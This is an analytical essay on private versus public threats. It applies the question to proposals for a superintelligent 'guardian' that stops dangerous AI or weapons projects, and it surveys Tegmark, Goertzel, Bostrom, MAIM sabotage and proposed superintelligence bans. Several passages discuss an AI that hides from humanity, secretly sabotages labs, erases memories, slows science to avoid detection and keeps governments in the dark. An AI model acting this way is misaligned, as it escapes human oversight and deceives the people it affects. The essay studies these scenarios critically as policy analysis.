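### Why private threats can work

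Announcing a threat makes it known, but also makes it humiliating for the target to give way. Traditional crisis models focused on the leader who makes the threat. That leader would face audience costs for backing down from a public threat, which makes it believable, whereas a private threat looks like cheap talk. In *Efficient Secrecy*, Kurizaki (2007) analyses a game in which the leader who receives the threat also has a domestic audience. He finds that a private threat can be as compelling as a public one, even though the target has less reason to believe it.

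Invented numbers can illustrate his reasoning. Suppose the target would lose 4 units by giving way and 10 if it were attacked. If it gave way in public, its leader would lose another 5 at home.

| Threat | Chance that the threatener means it | Expected loss from defiance | Loss from giving way |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public | 100% | 10 | 9 |
| Private | 50% | 5 | 4 |

The target prefers to give way in both cases, by the same margin of 1 unit. The public threat is twice as believable, but it also more than doubles the target's loss from giving way. It therefore fails if it loses even a modest amount of credibility. A target that put the chance of attack at 80% would expect to lose 8 units by defying the public threat and 9 by giving way. A private threat works whenever the target puts that chance above 40%. Failure is also more dangerous in public, because the threatener will suffer politically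 if it does not attack.

Kurizaki's historical example is the dispute between the United States and Canada over the border of southern Alaska. Britain still conducted Canada's foreign policy, and in 1903 the two sides referred the matter to a tribunal of three Americans, two Canadians and an English judge. President Theodore Roosevelt privately let British leaders know that he would send troops to mark the border if the tribunal failed to settle it. The English judge sided with the Americans. The result infuriated Canadians, but Britain had accepted a legal ruling without visibly surrendering to a threat. The case illustrates Kurizaki's logic but is weaker as proof, because London also wanted American friendship and the judge may simply have found the American claim stronger.

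One weakness of private threats is that they are easy to make. If leaders bluff too often, targets will put the chance of attack below 40% and ignore the threats. Trager's *Diplomatic Calculus in Anarchy* (2010) gives a reason why targets might still take them seriously. A state that threatens another, even in private, risks damaging their wider relationship. The target may look for new allies or start to arm. A state with little interest in the dispute would rather avoid that, so a threat is some evidence that the state making it cares about the dispute.

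Survey evidence suggests that making a threat privately reduces its credibility less than the older models implied. *Audience Costs and the Credibility of Public versus Private Threats* (2023) reports a survey in which 1,203 Americans judged how likely a country was to stand firm in crises whose details varied. Both public and private threats made the country seem more likely to stand firm, and public threats had only a slightly larger effect. However, the respondents were outside observers with nothing to lose by being wrong.

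The target of a private threat can also make it public. In 1797 French agents privately demanded a bribe from American envoys before they would open negotiations. The envoys refused, and the following spring President John Adams released their reports. The public outrage, which produced the slogan "Millions for defense but not one cent for tribute", made a compromise much harder, and the two countries fought an undeclared naval war. Leaders who publicize an insult can make it harder for themselves to back down. *Provocation, Public Opinion, and International Disputes* (Dafoe, Liu and colleagues, 2022) found that in China, leaders who invoke foreign provocations face more disapproval if they then fail to act tough.

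### Experiments on provocation

A threat can backfire if attempts at coercion make people more determined to resist. Historical cases are hard to interpret because the same dispute may cause both the provocation and the war. An attack may also give people new information about the attacker, which could justify a tougher policy even without wounded pride. *Coercion and Provocation* (Dafoe, Hatz and Zhang 2019) uses a survey experiment designed to separate these explanations.

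In February 2016, 1,761 Americans recruited online read about a tense dispute over American military operations in the East China Sea. They were randomly divided into five equal groups. One group read about no incident. The other four each read about a different one: China shot down an American plane and killed its pilot; a Chinese plane flew dangerously close to an American one and nearly hit it; the same manoeuvres ended in a collision that killed the American pilot; and an American pilot died in a storm.

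The shooting made respondents more willing to do everything the researchers asked about.

| Respondents willing to | No incident | China shoots down a plane |
|---|---|---|
| Use force to assert the American claim | 40% | 64% |
| Accept at least a low risk of war | 42% | 58% |
| Accept some economic costs | 57% | 66% |
| Accept some American military deaths | 27% | 38% |

These effects were six to ten times as large as the effect of telling people that the United States had a military advantage in the area rather than a disadvantage.

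Chinese pilots behaved the same way in the collision and near-miss versions, and only luck decided whether the planes touched. A collision should therefore reveal little about China that a near miss does not, and respondents' views of Chinese capabilities and intentions did not differ between the two. Even so, 58% supported force after a collision, compared with 46% after a near miss. Willingness to bear economic costs was also higher after a collision, at 66% compared with 58%. The increases in tolerance for deaths and for the risk of war were smaller and could have been due to chance. The death in the storm made no significant difference to any measure, so losing a pilot made people more determined only when he died while another country was provoking his own.

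Respondents still said avoiding a deadly conflict mattered most to them. But the shooting and the collision made them care more about punishing China and honouring the dead pilot. There was weaker evidence that they also cared more about America's reputation.

This is strong evidence that coercion can backfire with the public, but it concerns attacks rather than announcements. The experiment's closest equivalent to a threat that harms nobody is the near miss. In that group, 46% supported force, compared with 40% of those who read about no incident. With roughly 350 people in each group, a 6-point gap could easily be due to chance. The researchers also didn't compare public incidents with private ones. They base their claim that publicity makes an incident more provocative on their reading of history, in which the most provocative acts also tended to be explicit, insulting or deadly.

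*Provocation, Bargaining, and War* (Cho, Haynes and Yoder 2024) models threats that make the target more determined to resist. It finds that this danger can make a threat more believable, because a state that was not serious would be reluctant to anger its opponent. The target can therefore believe a provocative threat and still refuse to give way.

### When defiance is worth the risk

Suppose the enforcer in the earlier example announces its ban, and obeying now looks like submission. An actor who defies the ban gains *D* units of pride or standing, whether or not the attempt succeeds. The expected value of going ahead is then −17 + *D*, so the open threat stops deterring when *D* is above 17.

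Defiance pays at much lower values of *D* when enforcement is less reliable. If the enforcer stops a share *p* of attempts, defiance pays when *D* is greater than 30*p* − 10.

| Share of attempts stopped | Value of defiance at which deterrence fails |
|---|---|
| 90% | 17 |
| 60% | 8 |
| 40% | 2 |

A weak enforcer that announces itself thus deters people only if they don't care much about defying it. If only success brought glory, *D* would have to exceed 170 at a stopping rate of 90%, because the actor would have only a one-in-ten chance of gaining that glory. Pride therefore weakens deterrence less when the enforcer can make failed attempts look foolish than when it makes martyrs of the people it stops.

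Suppose the value of defiance varies evenly from 0 to 20 among the 100 people who want to commit the act. Under an open ban, fifteen of them will try and on average 1.5 will succeed, far fewer than the ten who would succeed under a hidden enforcer. But an open ban could do worse if it also attracts people who had no interest in the act until it was forbidden. They gain nothing from success itself, so they try only if defiance is worth more than 18 to them, which is true of one in ten if its value varies in the same way among them. With more than 850 such people, the open ban would produce more successes than the hidden enforcer. This seems unlikely for an act that takes great skill or money, but quite possible for one that takes little of either.

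A private warning would do better than either. Each of the 100 would know the odds and expect −17, and none would have an audience to impress. But the enforcer would have to know who they were and reach them before they acted. That is feasible when the potential offenders are a few governments, as in the crises Kurizaki analyzes. It is much less feasible when they could be anyone, and warning thousands of people privately would soon amount to a public announcement.

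### What publicity adds

A public ban can also prevent accidents, because people who mean no harm can learn where the line is. Schelling's thresholds work only if both sides can recognise them, and they cannot recognise a secret one. Even when one government has explained a line to another, the people who need to know about it may not be told. Washington had told Moscow before the B-59 incident how its ships would signal submarines to surface, but the submarine's crew seem not to have known.

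Other countries can support an announced rule by reporting violations, refusing to sell equipment or joining in punishing offenders, but they can't help a secret enforcer in these ways. After the Nyon conference in 1937, several navies could patrol the Mediterranean because their governments had publicly agreed which attacks they would answer. Such help also makes defiance less attractive. In the example, if it raised the stopping rate from 60% to 80%, defiance would have to be worth 14, rather than 8, for deterrence to fail.

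People are also more likely to accept punishment as fair if they could have known the rule. The legal philosopher Lon Fuller made this point in *The Morality of Law* (1964) with the story of a king who judges his subjects by a secret code. Fuller thought such a king had failed to make law at all. A public ban gives people the chance to obey it, and also to argue that it is wrong and should change. A ban that people think legitimate may provoke less defiance, because obeying a fair rule need not feel like submitting to whoever enforces it.

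Finally, publicity makes it harder for a government to back down from a threat. Defense One's *Why US Officials Are Revealing More about Cyber Ops* describes how Donald Trump's first administration let reporters learn of cyber operations against Iran and Russia. Disclosing an operation makes its methods harder to reuse, which suggests that the government cares enough to sacrifice them. Before the 2020 election, officials went further and told reporters that they were preparing to target senior Russian leaders if Moscow interfered, which put the administration's credibility at stake. According to the article, such advance warnings are more believable than disclosures about past operations, but also more likely to cause an escalation spiral, because voters will expect the government to follow through.

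## Proposals for an AI guardian and for open bans

A superintelligence is an AI system that greatly outperforms people at almost every mental task. Some writers on artificial intelligence have imagined one that acts as a guardian. It would be far stronger than any government and would protect humanity by stopping certain dangerous acts, such as building a rival superintelligence. Some imagined guardians rule openly and others stay out of sight. Carson sees secrecy as a way to keep a war limited, but the writers who imagine hidden guardians do not propose hiding for that reason.

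### Known and hidden guardians

*What is a Singleton?* (Bostrom 2005) used the word "singleton" for a world order with a single decision-making agency at the top. *Does Humanity Need an AI Nanny?* (Goertzel 2011) suggested building a temporary overseer. *Life 3.0* (Tegmark 2017) sketched twelve possible futures, including ones with a benevolent dictator, a gatekeeper and a protector god.

| Guardian | What it would stop | Would people know it exists? | Would they notice it acting? |
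|---|---|---|---|
| Singleton run by a machine | Any threat to its supremacy | Not specified | Hardly ever in daily life |
| AI Nanny | Technologies that threaten its ability to do its job | Apparently | Not discussed |
| Benevolent dictator | Violence, weapons and rival superintelligences | Yes | Yes |
| Gatekeeper | Rival superintelligences only | Probably | Often not |
| Protector god | Disasters and other causes of unhappiness | Many would doubt it | No |

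A singleton could be a democratic world republic, a dictatorship or a superintelligent machine. Bostrom thinks the machine's presence might be "virtually undetectable" in everyday life, because it could confine itself to enforcing a few background conditions, such as security. People might know about it but rarely think about it, as with their central bank. Bostrom is arguing that a singleton need not meddle and expand as large bureaucracies do. He gives no argument for keeping its existence secret.

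He writes that a singleton could prevent arms races, which independent states may be unable to stop by themselves. But creating one could be dangerous, especially if one nation tried to do it by force while others could still resist. The danger of war may therefore be greatest before the guardian is in control, when its builders have something to hide.

Goertzel proposes an AI only somewhat more intelligent than people that would control a huge number of robots and have access to worldwide surveillance. It would prevent the development of technologies that threaten its other goals, and would have to hand over control to a more intelligent AI within 200 years. He argues that technology lets people do ever more damage with ever fewer resources, and that governments are too slow to keep up. In his later journal article, *Should Humanity Build a Global AI Nanny to Delay the Singularity*, he also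 considers a version that would hold back superintelligence forever.

Goertzel does not discuss whether the Nanny should hide. He seems to assume that people would know about it, since it would have to listen to thoughtful humans who believed it was misinterpreting its goals. It would also be strongly inhibited from doing anything that most people would oppose "if they knew about the action in advance". This rule does not require the Nanny to tell anyone what it does, so it could secretly wreck a laboratory if it predicted that a majority would approve. The rule also offers little protection against war, because most people might approve of an attack on a laboratory that belonged to a nuclear-armed state with a small share of the world's population.

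Goertzel accepts that one group might install the Nanny without asking anyone's permission, but he sees an advantage in an open, international and democratic project. His clearest argument about secrecy is that outsiders who suspected the developers of including a secret override might capture and torture them to get the password. In this example, secrecy makes rivals more aggressive because they cannot tell what the hidden system is for, whereas the rivals Carson describes usually know roughly what the other side is doing.

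Outsiders might fear the Nanny even if they trusted its builders. According to LessWrong's *Nanny AI*, the researchers Luke Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon objected that making a Nanny safe would require solving most of the problems of making a fully "friendly" superintelligence. Goertzel thinks the Nanny would be much easier to build than a friendly superintelligence. If he is wrong, a government that learned of the project would have good reason to try to stop it, whether or not the developers had announced it.

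### Why the protector god hides

Tegmark presents his scenarios to help readers decide what they want, and gives drawbacks for each. His benevolent dictator is the most open of the three guardians. Everyone knows it runs society and wears a bracelet that can monitor, punish, sedate or kill them. The dictator bans weapons, violence and attempts to build a rival superintelligence. Some people resent these rules but keep quiet because challenging the machine would be suicidal. The dictator can therefore deter people, which a hidden guardian could not do, though Tegmark also imagines most of them approving of its rule.

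The gatekeeper's only task is to prevent another superintelligence while interfering as little as possible, so its methods are discreet. It would begin by spreading ideas that favour human self-determination. If researchers went ahead anyway, it would try to discourage them, then distract them, and finally sabotage their work, perhaps by erasing their progress from their computers and even from their memories. Tegmark expects the decision to build a gatekeeper to be controversial, which suggests that the public would know it existed even if nobody noticed particular acts of sabotage. It would not intervene to prevent a nuclear war, or even human extinction, unless someone was also building a superintelligence.

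The protector god does far more, and hides so well that many people doubt it exists. Had it existed in the 1930s, it might have given Hitler a fatal stroke. It might also stop an accidental nuclear war in a way that people put down to luck. Tegmark says that hiding makes people happier, because they find more meaning in life if they feel in control of their own destiny. Under the benevolent dictator, many come to feel that nothing they do matters. A protector god that announced itself would spoil this sense of control even if it never threatened anyone.

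In Tegmark's account, the protector god has to let some preventable suffering happen to stay hidden, because too many lucky escapes would reveal it. He compares this to the British codebreakers of the Second World War, who, according to the film *The Imitation Game*, acted on only some of their warnings of submarine attacks. The codebreakers were hiding from an enemy that could have changed its codes, so they illustrate the operational-security reason for secrecy better than they illustrate Carson's. The protector god also has to withhold most of its inventions, and it may slow down human science so that nobody develops the means to detect it.

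This last drawback matters for a guardian meant to stop dangerous research, because a long run of failed projects would itself be suspicious. If one in five superintelligence projects would fail for ordinary reasons, three failures in a row would happen by chance 0.8% of the time, and ten in a row about once in ten million. The guardian could let some projects succeed at lesser goals or make researchers lose interest, but it could not stop every project and still make the failures look like chance.

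### Other arguments about concealment

Few authors have argued directly about whether such a system should hide. Dhillon (2025), in *A Silent Universe and the Future of AGI*, argues that an artificial general intelligence (AGI, usually meaning an AI that can do the full range of human mental work) should hide, but from extraterrestrials. Dhillon starts from the possibility that space seems silent because older civilisations destroy any newcomer they notice. An AGI that grew quickly and visibly might look like a threat to them, so it should pass off its energy use, computing and inventions as ordinary human progress. It would also keep social and technological change within normal historical limits, much as Tegmark's protector god might hold back science.

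Dhillon considers whether the AGI could do better by announcing that it was friendly, and answers that distant observers might take the announcement for a trick and strike first. Like Carson's argument, this one is about escalation, but here concealment protects the AGI only if the observers never detect it, whereas Carson's signal of restraint depends on detection.

A forum post, *Risk Spectrum for Undisclosed AGI Development and Deployment*, describes something closer to a hidden guardian on Earth. In its "Hidden Benevolent Steward" scenario, a private group with good intentions builds an AGI that quietly influences events to reduce the risk of catastrophe while preparing the public to learn that it exists. The post gives this a 5–10% chance within five years. It warns that the group might impose values that others do not share, and that a change of leadership could ruin the arrangement.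 Outsiders unaware of the group would find it harder to correct either problem.

*Training AGI in Secret would be Unsafe and Unethical* criticizes secrecy by developers. It predicts that, by default, the first AGI will be kept secret for some months, known only to a few teams, the company's leaders and its security staff. The essay is about companies' conduct, not an AI that conceals itself, but its objection would also apply to the developers of a hidden guardian if they built it without telling the public.

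### Campaigns for an open ban

Campaigners who want to stop superintelligence have mostly asked governments to ban it openly. In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that Tegmark co-founded, organised a statement calling for a ban on developing it. According to Castanet's *Prince Harry, Meghan join call for ban on development of AI 'superintelligence'*, the ban would last until scientists broadly agreed that development would be safe and controllable and there was "strong public buy-in". The signatories ranged from the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio to Steve Bannon, a former adviser to Donald Trump.

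Another signatory, the computer scientist Stuart Russell, said the statement was not a ban "in the usual sense", only a demand for adequate safety measures. The 30-word statement names no enforcer or penalty, but it does require publicity, because people cannot agree to lift a ban they do not know about. The News International's *2026 Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026) describes a later declaration that repeats both conditions and also calls for an off-switch on powerful systems and criminal penalties for executives whose systems cause catastrophic harm.

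Persuasion's *We Need an International Treaty to Ban Superintelligence*, published in June 2026, makes the general case that superintelligent systems would pursue their own objectives and that nobody knows how to keep them under control. A treaty would have to be more specific. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, published in November 2025 by Aaron Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit in California, gives a detailed proposal in which the United States and China would lead a coalition that limits how much computing power anyone may use to train an AI. Because the members would not trust one another, they would track AI chips and check how their owners used them. Scher and his colleagues acknowledge that the political will for such an agreement does not yet exist.

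Legislators took up the idea in September 2026. On 8 September, the British MP Alex Sobel introduced a bill that Miotti, in *Superintelligent AI is an extinction risk. We must ban it*, calls the world's first to prohibit superintelligence. It would ban development in Britain and require the government to promote an international agreement. In the United States, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar announced their own bill. Barrett (2026) reports in *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'* that it would make the ban permanent and create a cabinet-level department to police the industry. A permanent ban is stricter than the one in the 2025 statement, which allowed for the ban to end.

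Neither bill had become law by early October 2026, and no treaty was in force. The American government had opposed international rules at a summit in New Delhi in February, where the White House adviser Michael Kratsios said "we totally reject global governance of AI" (Common Dreams, *Bucking 'Huge Consensus' at India Summit, Trump Admin Opposes Global AI Guardrails*, 2026). In September, world leaders at the United Nations called for reining in the race to superintelligence. Aguirre's *Statement* (2026), a response from the Future of Life Institute, welcomed their calls for pacing and coordination but asked for practical solutions.

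Andrea Miotti, who runs the campaign group ControlAI, thinks pacing would not be enough, because a slower race would still end in superintelligence. In *Governments Must Prohibit Superintelligent AI While We Still Can*, he urges governments to act now instead of waiting for another "warning shot". In the earlier article, he also calls on the United States and its allies to "prevent and deter" development anywhere in the world, starting with bilateral agreements. But carrying out a deterrent threat against a nuclear-armed state could start the kind of war that limits on AI are partly meant to prevent.

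### Deterrence by sabotage

Center for AI Safety director Dan Hendrycks, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI, argue in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) that states will make such threats even without a ban. They reason that a state has cause to fear a rival's superintelligence because the rival could lose control of it, which would endanger everyone, or keep control and might then be able to dominate everyone else. They therefore expect states to disable threatening projects before those projects succeed. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, by analogy with the mutual assured destruction of the nuclear age.

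The steps in *Superintelligence Strategy* run from covert to overt. At first a state spies on its rival's AI projects and quietly sabotages them, for example by having insiders tamper with a model or hackers degrade its training. The precedent is Stuxnet, the computer worm that secretly damaged Iranian centrifuges. If quiet methods are too limited, the state can attack a data centre's power or cooling in ways its rival will notice. Bombing data centres comes later, though the paper considers this probably unnecessary, and broader hostilities are the last step. The paper recommends that states make these steps clear to one another, so that nobody mistakes an attack on an AI project for the start of a wider war, and that they build data centres away from cities.

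MAIM thus combines a public threat with operations that may be secret, just as the gatekeeper could be known to exist while its sabotage goes unnoticed. Secrecy weakens deterrence, because a company whose training run fails may blame its own software. In that case, sabotage would still delay the project but would not persuade the company's government to stop. Conversely, once states have announced that they sabotage one another, a government may blame a rival for an ordinary bug and retaliate.

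*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) treats this "threat of sabotage" as one of several ways the world might handle advanced AI, and possibly the default. It describes a similar ladder, from cyberattacks and model poisoning up to destroying data centres or chip supply chains. No sabotage might be needed if the threat alone made states police themselves. But the paper says only that the consequences of breaking the rules are "hopefully" large enough to deter, and the arrangement could also work through repeated attacks.

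Critics doubt that states could tell when to act. The political scientist Jason Ross Arnold argued in *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) that MAIM depends on governments seeing how close their rivals are to superintelligence, which is harder than its proponents allow. The number of chips in a data centre reveals little about a breakthrough in software, so a government could miss a dangerous project or attack a harmless one.

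The second mistake could be serious, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose 5 of 100 large AI projects are truly dangerous, and intelligence agencies flag 90% of dangerous projects and 10% of harmless ones. On average, they would flag 14 projects, of which 9.5 (68%) would be harmless. If a state bombed all 14 and each attack had a 10% chance of starting a war, the chance of at least one war would be 77%. If it used covert sabotage instead, with a 1% chance of war each time, the chance of at least one war would be 13%.

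The example suggests why the strategy begins with covert steps, but it assumes that these steps work. If quiet sabotage usually failed, the state would have to accept the danger or move to attacks that its rival could not ignore. Better information would help at every step. If inspections reduced false alarms from 10% to 1% of harmless projects, only 17% of the flagged projects would be harmless, and the state would have fewer than half as many targets. Inspections on that scale would need the consent of the inspected states, which the treaty proposals are meant to obtain.

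## Whether a hidden guardian would gain the same benefit

Quiet sabotage is less likely than bombing to start a war, because it gives the other side less to answer. Taken to its limit, that reasoning favours a guardian nobody knows about. Neither Carson nor Tegmark draws this conclusion. Carson writes about governments that join other people's wars, and Tegmark's protector god hides so that people go on feeling in control of their lives. Putting the two together gives an argument by analogy:

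1. An open prohibition humiliates the states it binds.
2. Their publics demand defiance.
3. Their leaders then resist the guardian, or race to finish the forbidden project before it can act.
4. A hidden guardian issues no public challenge, so nobody has to defy it.
5. A hidden guardian therefore avoids this kind of escalation.

This argument and most of the objections to it are extrapolations from Carson's theory, since nobody has ever observed a guardian. But historians and former officials have studied real governments that stopped a rival's weapons project, openly or in secret.

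### Do bans provoke defiance?

About 190 states belong to the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, which lets five of them keep nuclear weapons and forbids the rest to acquire any. In most of them, the public has not felt humiliated enough to demand a bomb. India refused to join, and the Indian politician Jaswant Singh called the arrangement "nuclear apartheid". When India tested nuclear weapons in May 1998, about nine in ten respondents to a newspaper poll in six large cities approved. Pakistan tested its own weapons 17 days after the first Indian explosion, under heavy pressure from its public and opposition politicians.

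Indians' main objection was that the rule exempted the states that had written it. A guardian that banned a weapon for everyone would remove that grievance, unless one country had built the guardian. In that case, people elsewhere would see the ban as that country's demand, and the first three premises would look much more plausible.

The best evidence that leaders race comes from Iraq. In June 1981 Israel bombed the Osirak reactor near Baghdad and announced it the next day. Prime Minister Menachem Begin said Israel would not let an enemy develop weapons of mass destruction. Iraq's interest in a nuclear weapon before the attack was "more aspirational than operational", according to the University of Southern California's Dornsife college. Braut-Hegghammer used new Iraqi sources in *Revisiting Osirak* and concluded that the attack started a covert weapons programme. The attack also forced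 Iraq onto a slower, harder technical route, but ten years later the country was on the threshold of a nuclear capability.

After Israel bombed the Osirak reactor, Saddam Hussein did speed up his nuclear weapons programme, but he did so in secret, and a secret programme cannot satisfy a public that wants to see defiance. He may have wanted a weapon to deter the next attack, a motive he would also have had if Israel had said nothing about the bombing. Osirak is good evidence that stopping a project can make a leader more determined, but poor evidence that Israel's announcement was to blame.

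Begin's declaration did not stop Syria from starting to build a reactor about twenty years later. Bashar al-Assad presumably thought he could hide it. An announced ban deters people only if they expect the enforcer to find out about violations.

### Who the rivals are

In Carson's theory, two governments each fear a larger war and face hawks at home. It is not obvious who would fill these roles once a guardian exists.

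The two sides could be the guardian and humanity. Escalation would then mean that governments attacked the guardian's computers or built a second superintelligence to fight it. But a guardian far stronger than any army would have little to fear from this. It would also have no voters or generals pressing it to hit back, so only the human side would face that pressure to escalate. People could still hurt themselves, for example by shutting down power grids to cut off the guardian's electricity, and a guardian built to protect them would want to prevent that. It would therefore have a reason to avoid provoking them. But unlike Washington and Moscow over Korea, the two sides would not be in the same position, because the guardian would be more afraid for the people it guards than for itself.

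Strength also creates an awkward trade-off, which some invented numbers make plain.

| | Weaker guardian | Stronger guardian |
|---|---|---|
| Share of open resistance it could stop | 80% | 99.9% |
| Chance that one secret operation gives it away | 5% | 0.1% |
| Chance of staying hidden through 50 operations | 8% | 95% |

The stronger guardian can hide but has little need to, because open resistance would almost never succeed. The weaker one has good reason to hide but will almost certainly be unable to. The argument for concealment is strongest for a guardian that is much better at deception than at force, such as a program that can corrupt a laboratory's files but cannot stop a missile. Such a guardian is conceivable, but Tegmark expects the two abilities to grow together because he thinks hiding gets easier as an AI's technology advances.

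The rivals could instead be states, with the guardian as a third party. A declared guardian could then reassure both sides in a way that a hidden one could not. If two countries each fear that the other is developing an engineered virus, and both know that a guardian will stop either of them, each can safely give up its own programme. If the guardian hides, it may stop both programmes and still leave both governments afraid. They will go on recruiting scientists, spying on each other and perhaps planning a first strike against a danger that no longer exists. Secrecy would then preserve the fear that drives escalation between states, which is Carson's subject.

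### When nobody detects it

The Americans in Korea learned something from the Soviet pilots' disguises because they saw through them. No rival sees a wholly hidden guardian, so the guardian cannot signal restraint and no rival can help keep its secret. Only the domestic half of Carson's theory still applies, in its simplest form, which is that people do not get angry about what they do not know. That benefit is real, but anyone who acts undetected gets it, whatever their purpose. The guardian's reason for secrecy would be close to the operational-security explanation that Carson set out to supplement.

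The guardian's secrecy would be only weak evidence of restraint to the few leaders who knew about it. The Soviet disguises were informative because they made the pilots worse at fighting, but a machine with superhuman abilities might be almost as effective in hiding. A guardian with dangerous aims would then hide just as readily as a benign one. The leaders would learn more from what it left alone, much as American analysts in 1952 judged Soviet caution partly by where the pilots flew. If it stopped engineered viruses for twenty years and never interfered with elections or ordinary armies, that would be some evidence of restraint.

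These leaders would also have a strong motive to collude, because few presidents would want to tell voters that someone else has final authority over national defence. But they would have to keep the secret for a long time. If ten governments know, and each has a 2% chance of revealing it in any year, the chance that it stays secret for thirty years is about 0.2%. If each government's yearly chance of revealing it is 0.1%, the chance that it stays secret rises to about 74%. Each new president or prime minister is another person who might decide that the public ought to know.

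### One failed project, four guardians

In a hypothetical case, a government secretly builds a plant to produce an engineered virus as a weapon, which the guardian does not allow. In the plant's third year, the freezers fail overnight, ruining the only samples. The consequences depend on who knows about the guardian.

If the guardian stays wholly hidden, the director of the plant blames the contractor who installed the freezers, dismisses him and starts again with better ones. Something similar happened at Natanz, Iran's uranium enrichment plant, before anyone had identified the Stuxnet worm. Alexandra Van Dine, who works on cyber security at the Nuclear Threat Initiative, writes that centrifuges there broke at unusually high rates in late 2009 and 2010. According to the reporter David Sanger, interviewed for WGBH's *Obama's Secret Wars Against America's Threats* (2012), the Iranians fired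 people and took centrifuges offline while they looked for the fault. An official told him the aim was "to make them feel stupid". Leaders who cannot explain a failure may also blame a rival state and retaliate against it.

The Iranians did not give up, because they did not know that anyone was stopping them. American officials estimated that one attack, which brought down 1,000 centrifuges, delayed Iran by 18 months to two years, but some outside experts told Sanger that Iran recovered fairly quickly. A hidden guardian would have to intervene again after each recovery.

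A hidden guardian might still discourage governments by making the forbidden weapon look impossible. Suppose success is worth 10 units, an attempt costs 1.5, and governments start with no idea how difficult the work is. Laplace's rule of succession puts the chance of success after *n* failures in a row at 1/(*n* + 2). After four failures, the next attempt is worth 10/6, or about 1.7 units, so a government tries again. After five, it is worth only about 1.4, so the government stops, without feeling threatened. But governments seldom publish the failures of their secret weapons projects, so each may have to make five attempts of its own.

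If only a few leaders know about the guardian, it can tell the president privately why the freezers failed. Because the public doesn't know about the warning, he can close the plant without seeming to surrender, which is why Kurizaki thinks private threats can work. Other leaders who know about the guardian will probably not build such plants, but a terrorist group that has never heard of it may well try.

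The president cannot tell the generals who wanted the weapon why he cancelled it, so they may think him a coward, just as Weeks expects voters to blame a leader who acts in secret and appears to be doing nothing. He may also start again somewhere he thinks the guardian cannot see, as Saddam did after Osirak. Tegmark's book suggests a drastic solution in one version of its story, where the people who built the first superintelligence hand over control to it and it then erases everyone's knowledge that it exists. Leaders could then no longer leak the secret, but the guardian would not deter them either.

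If the guardian is an open secret, newspapers write about it and most people half believe them, but no government confirms it. The closest real case, though an imperfect one, is Israel's destruction of the Syrian reactor in 2007. Syrians knew that Israeli aircraft had come, but their government hid what the aircraft had destroyed.

Amos Yadlin, who had flown in the Osirak raid, was Israel's chief of military intelligence in 2007. Yadlin and Siman-Tov (2018), in *The Attack on the Nuclear Reactor in Syria*, explain that the planners wanted to leave Assad "room for denial". This had been less of a concern when Israel bombed Osirak in 1981, because Iraq had no border with Israel, had no ballistic missiles that could reach it, and was already fighting Iran. Syria could hit back hard, and it had watched Israel's army perform poorly in Lebanon the year before. Israeli intelligence judged that Assad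 would probably not go to war if the attack was discreet and Israel did not claim it. He would not want to admit to Syrians that he had failed to defend the reactor, or to other governments that he had broken the non-proliferation treaty.

That prediction could have been wrong, and others disagreed with it. Brookings' *Iran the Lesson of September 6*, written soon after the raid, called some form of Syrian retaliation "all but certain". According to the Israeli news site Ynet, Assad did no more than reserve the right to respond, and not necessarily "bomb for bomb".

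Other governments stayed quiet too. The Arms Control Association's *Israel's Airstrike on Syria's Reactor* contrasts the silence of 2007 with the international outcry over the 1981 attack. Governments could at first say that they lacked information, but they stayed silent even after the CIA presented its evidence in April 2008. The Forward's *Israeli Silence on Syria Is Strategic*, about a later air strike, suggests one reason. If Israel does not boast, neighbours such as Turkey and Jordan can keep cooperating with it discreetly instead of having to distance themselves.

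Of all the historical cases, this one gives the argument for concealment the most support. Yet Assad stayed silent partly because Syria had publicly signed a treaty that forbade what he was doing. Without that ban, he could have shown the world the ruins of a lawful power station and demanded revenge. The combination of an open prohibition and enforcement for which Israel took no credit seems to have kept the peace. A wholly hidden guardian could not offer that combination, because it would have no announced rule that anyone could be ashamed of breaking.

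The evidence on deterrence is weaker. The Christian Science Monitor's *Israel sends Middle East a message with Syrian airstrike* reports that Israel's intelligence chief said after the raid that the country's deterrence had "been restored", though he had an interest in saying so. Israel later used the same policy against arms shipments to Hezbollah, the Lebanese militia. *What Happened to Israel's Policy of Ambiguity vis-à-vis Syria?* (Even, 2018) cites a retiring air force commander who said in 2017 that Israel had attacked such weapons close to a hundred times in five years, "under the radar" so as not to be dragged into a war. Assad never responded, which the paper attributes mainly to the civil war he was fighting, but the shipments continued. A convoy is much cheaper to replace than a reactor, so the same policy might deter large projects better than small ones.

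If the guardian is declared, everyone knows that it exists and what it forbids. If it also announces that it ruined the freezers, the president has to answer an insult in front of his own country, and the argument for concealment applies in full. But the guardian could publish the rule without announcing everything it does, and let the president say the freezers failed on their own. Voters who knew the rule might also be angry with him for breaking it, particularly if a leak from the plant would have killed them.

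| Guardian | What the leaders believe | What the public demands | Are others deterred? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wholly hidden | Their own staff made a mistake | Nothing | No, though failures they hear about may discourage them |
| Known to a few leaders | The guardian stopped them | Nothing, unless the secret leaks | Only those who have been told |
| Open secret | The guardian probably stopped them | Some want defiance, and denial calms them while doubt remains | Partly |
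| Declared | The guardian stopped them | Defiance if the ban seems unfair or the guardian boasts | Yes, if they expect it to find out |

### The case for hiding

A hidden guardian issues no public challenge, so a leader can give in without losing face. If all anyone sees is a broken freezer, the opposition can't press the president to retaliate. This matters most where the public is proud and the president is weak, because he might be willing to drop the project if he could do it quietly. The Syrian case suggests that even a dictator with missiles may do so when given the chance.

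A hidden guardian can also reveal itself later if secrecy works badly, whereas it could not easily undo an announcement. If nobody knows how people would react to a guardian, that is some reason to start with secrecy. This may be a better reason for secrecy than the analogy with Carson's wars, and it does not depend on anyone detecting anything.

It is hard to say whether people would feel humiliated by something so much stronger than every government, since they do not usually feel insulted by the weather. If most people were resentful but silent, like the subjects of Tegmark's benevolent dictator, a declared guardian would meet obedience more often than war, and hiding would prevent little conflict.

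### The case for openness

Declaring the ban should lead to fewer attempts, and so fewer chances for something to go wrong. An accident at the virus plant could release the virus during the three years before the guardian acts and the freezers fail. If the ban were declared, a government that expected to fail might never build the plant.

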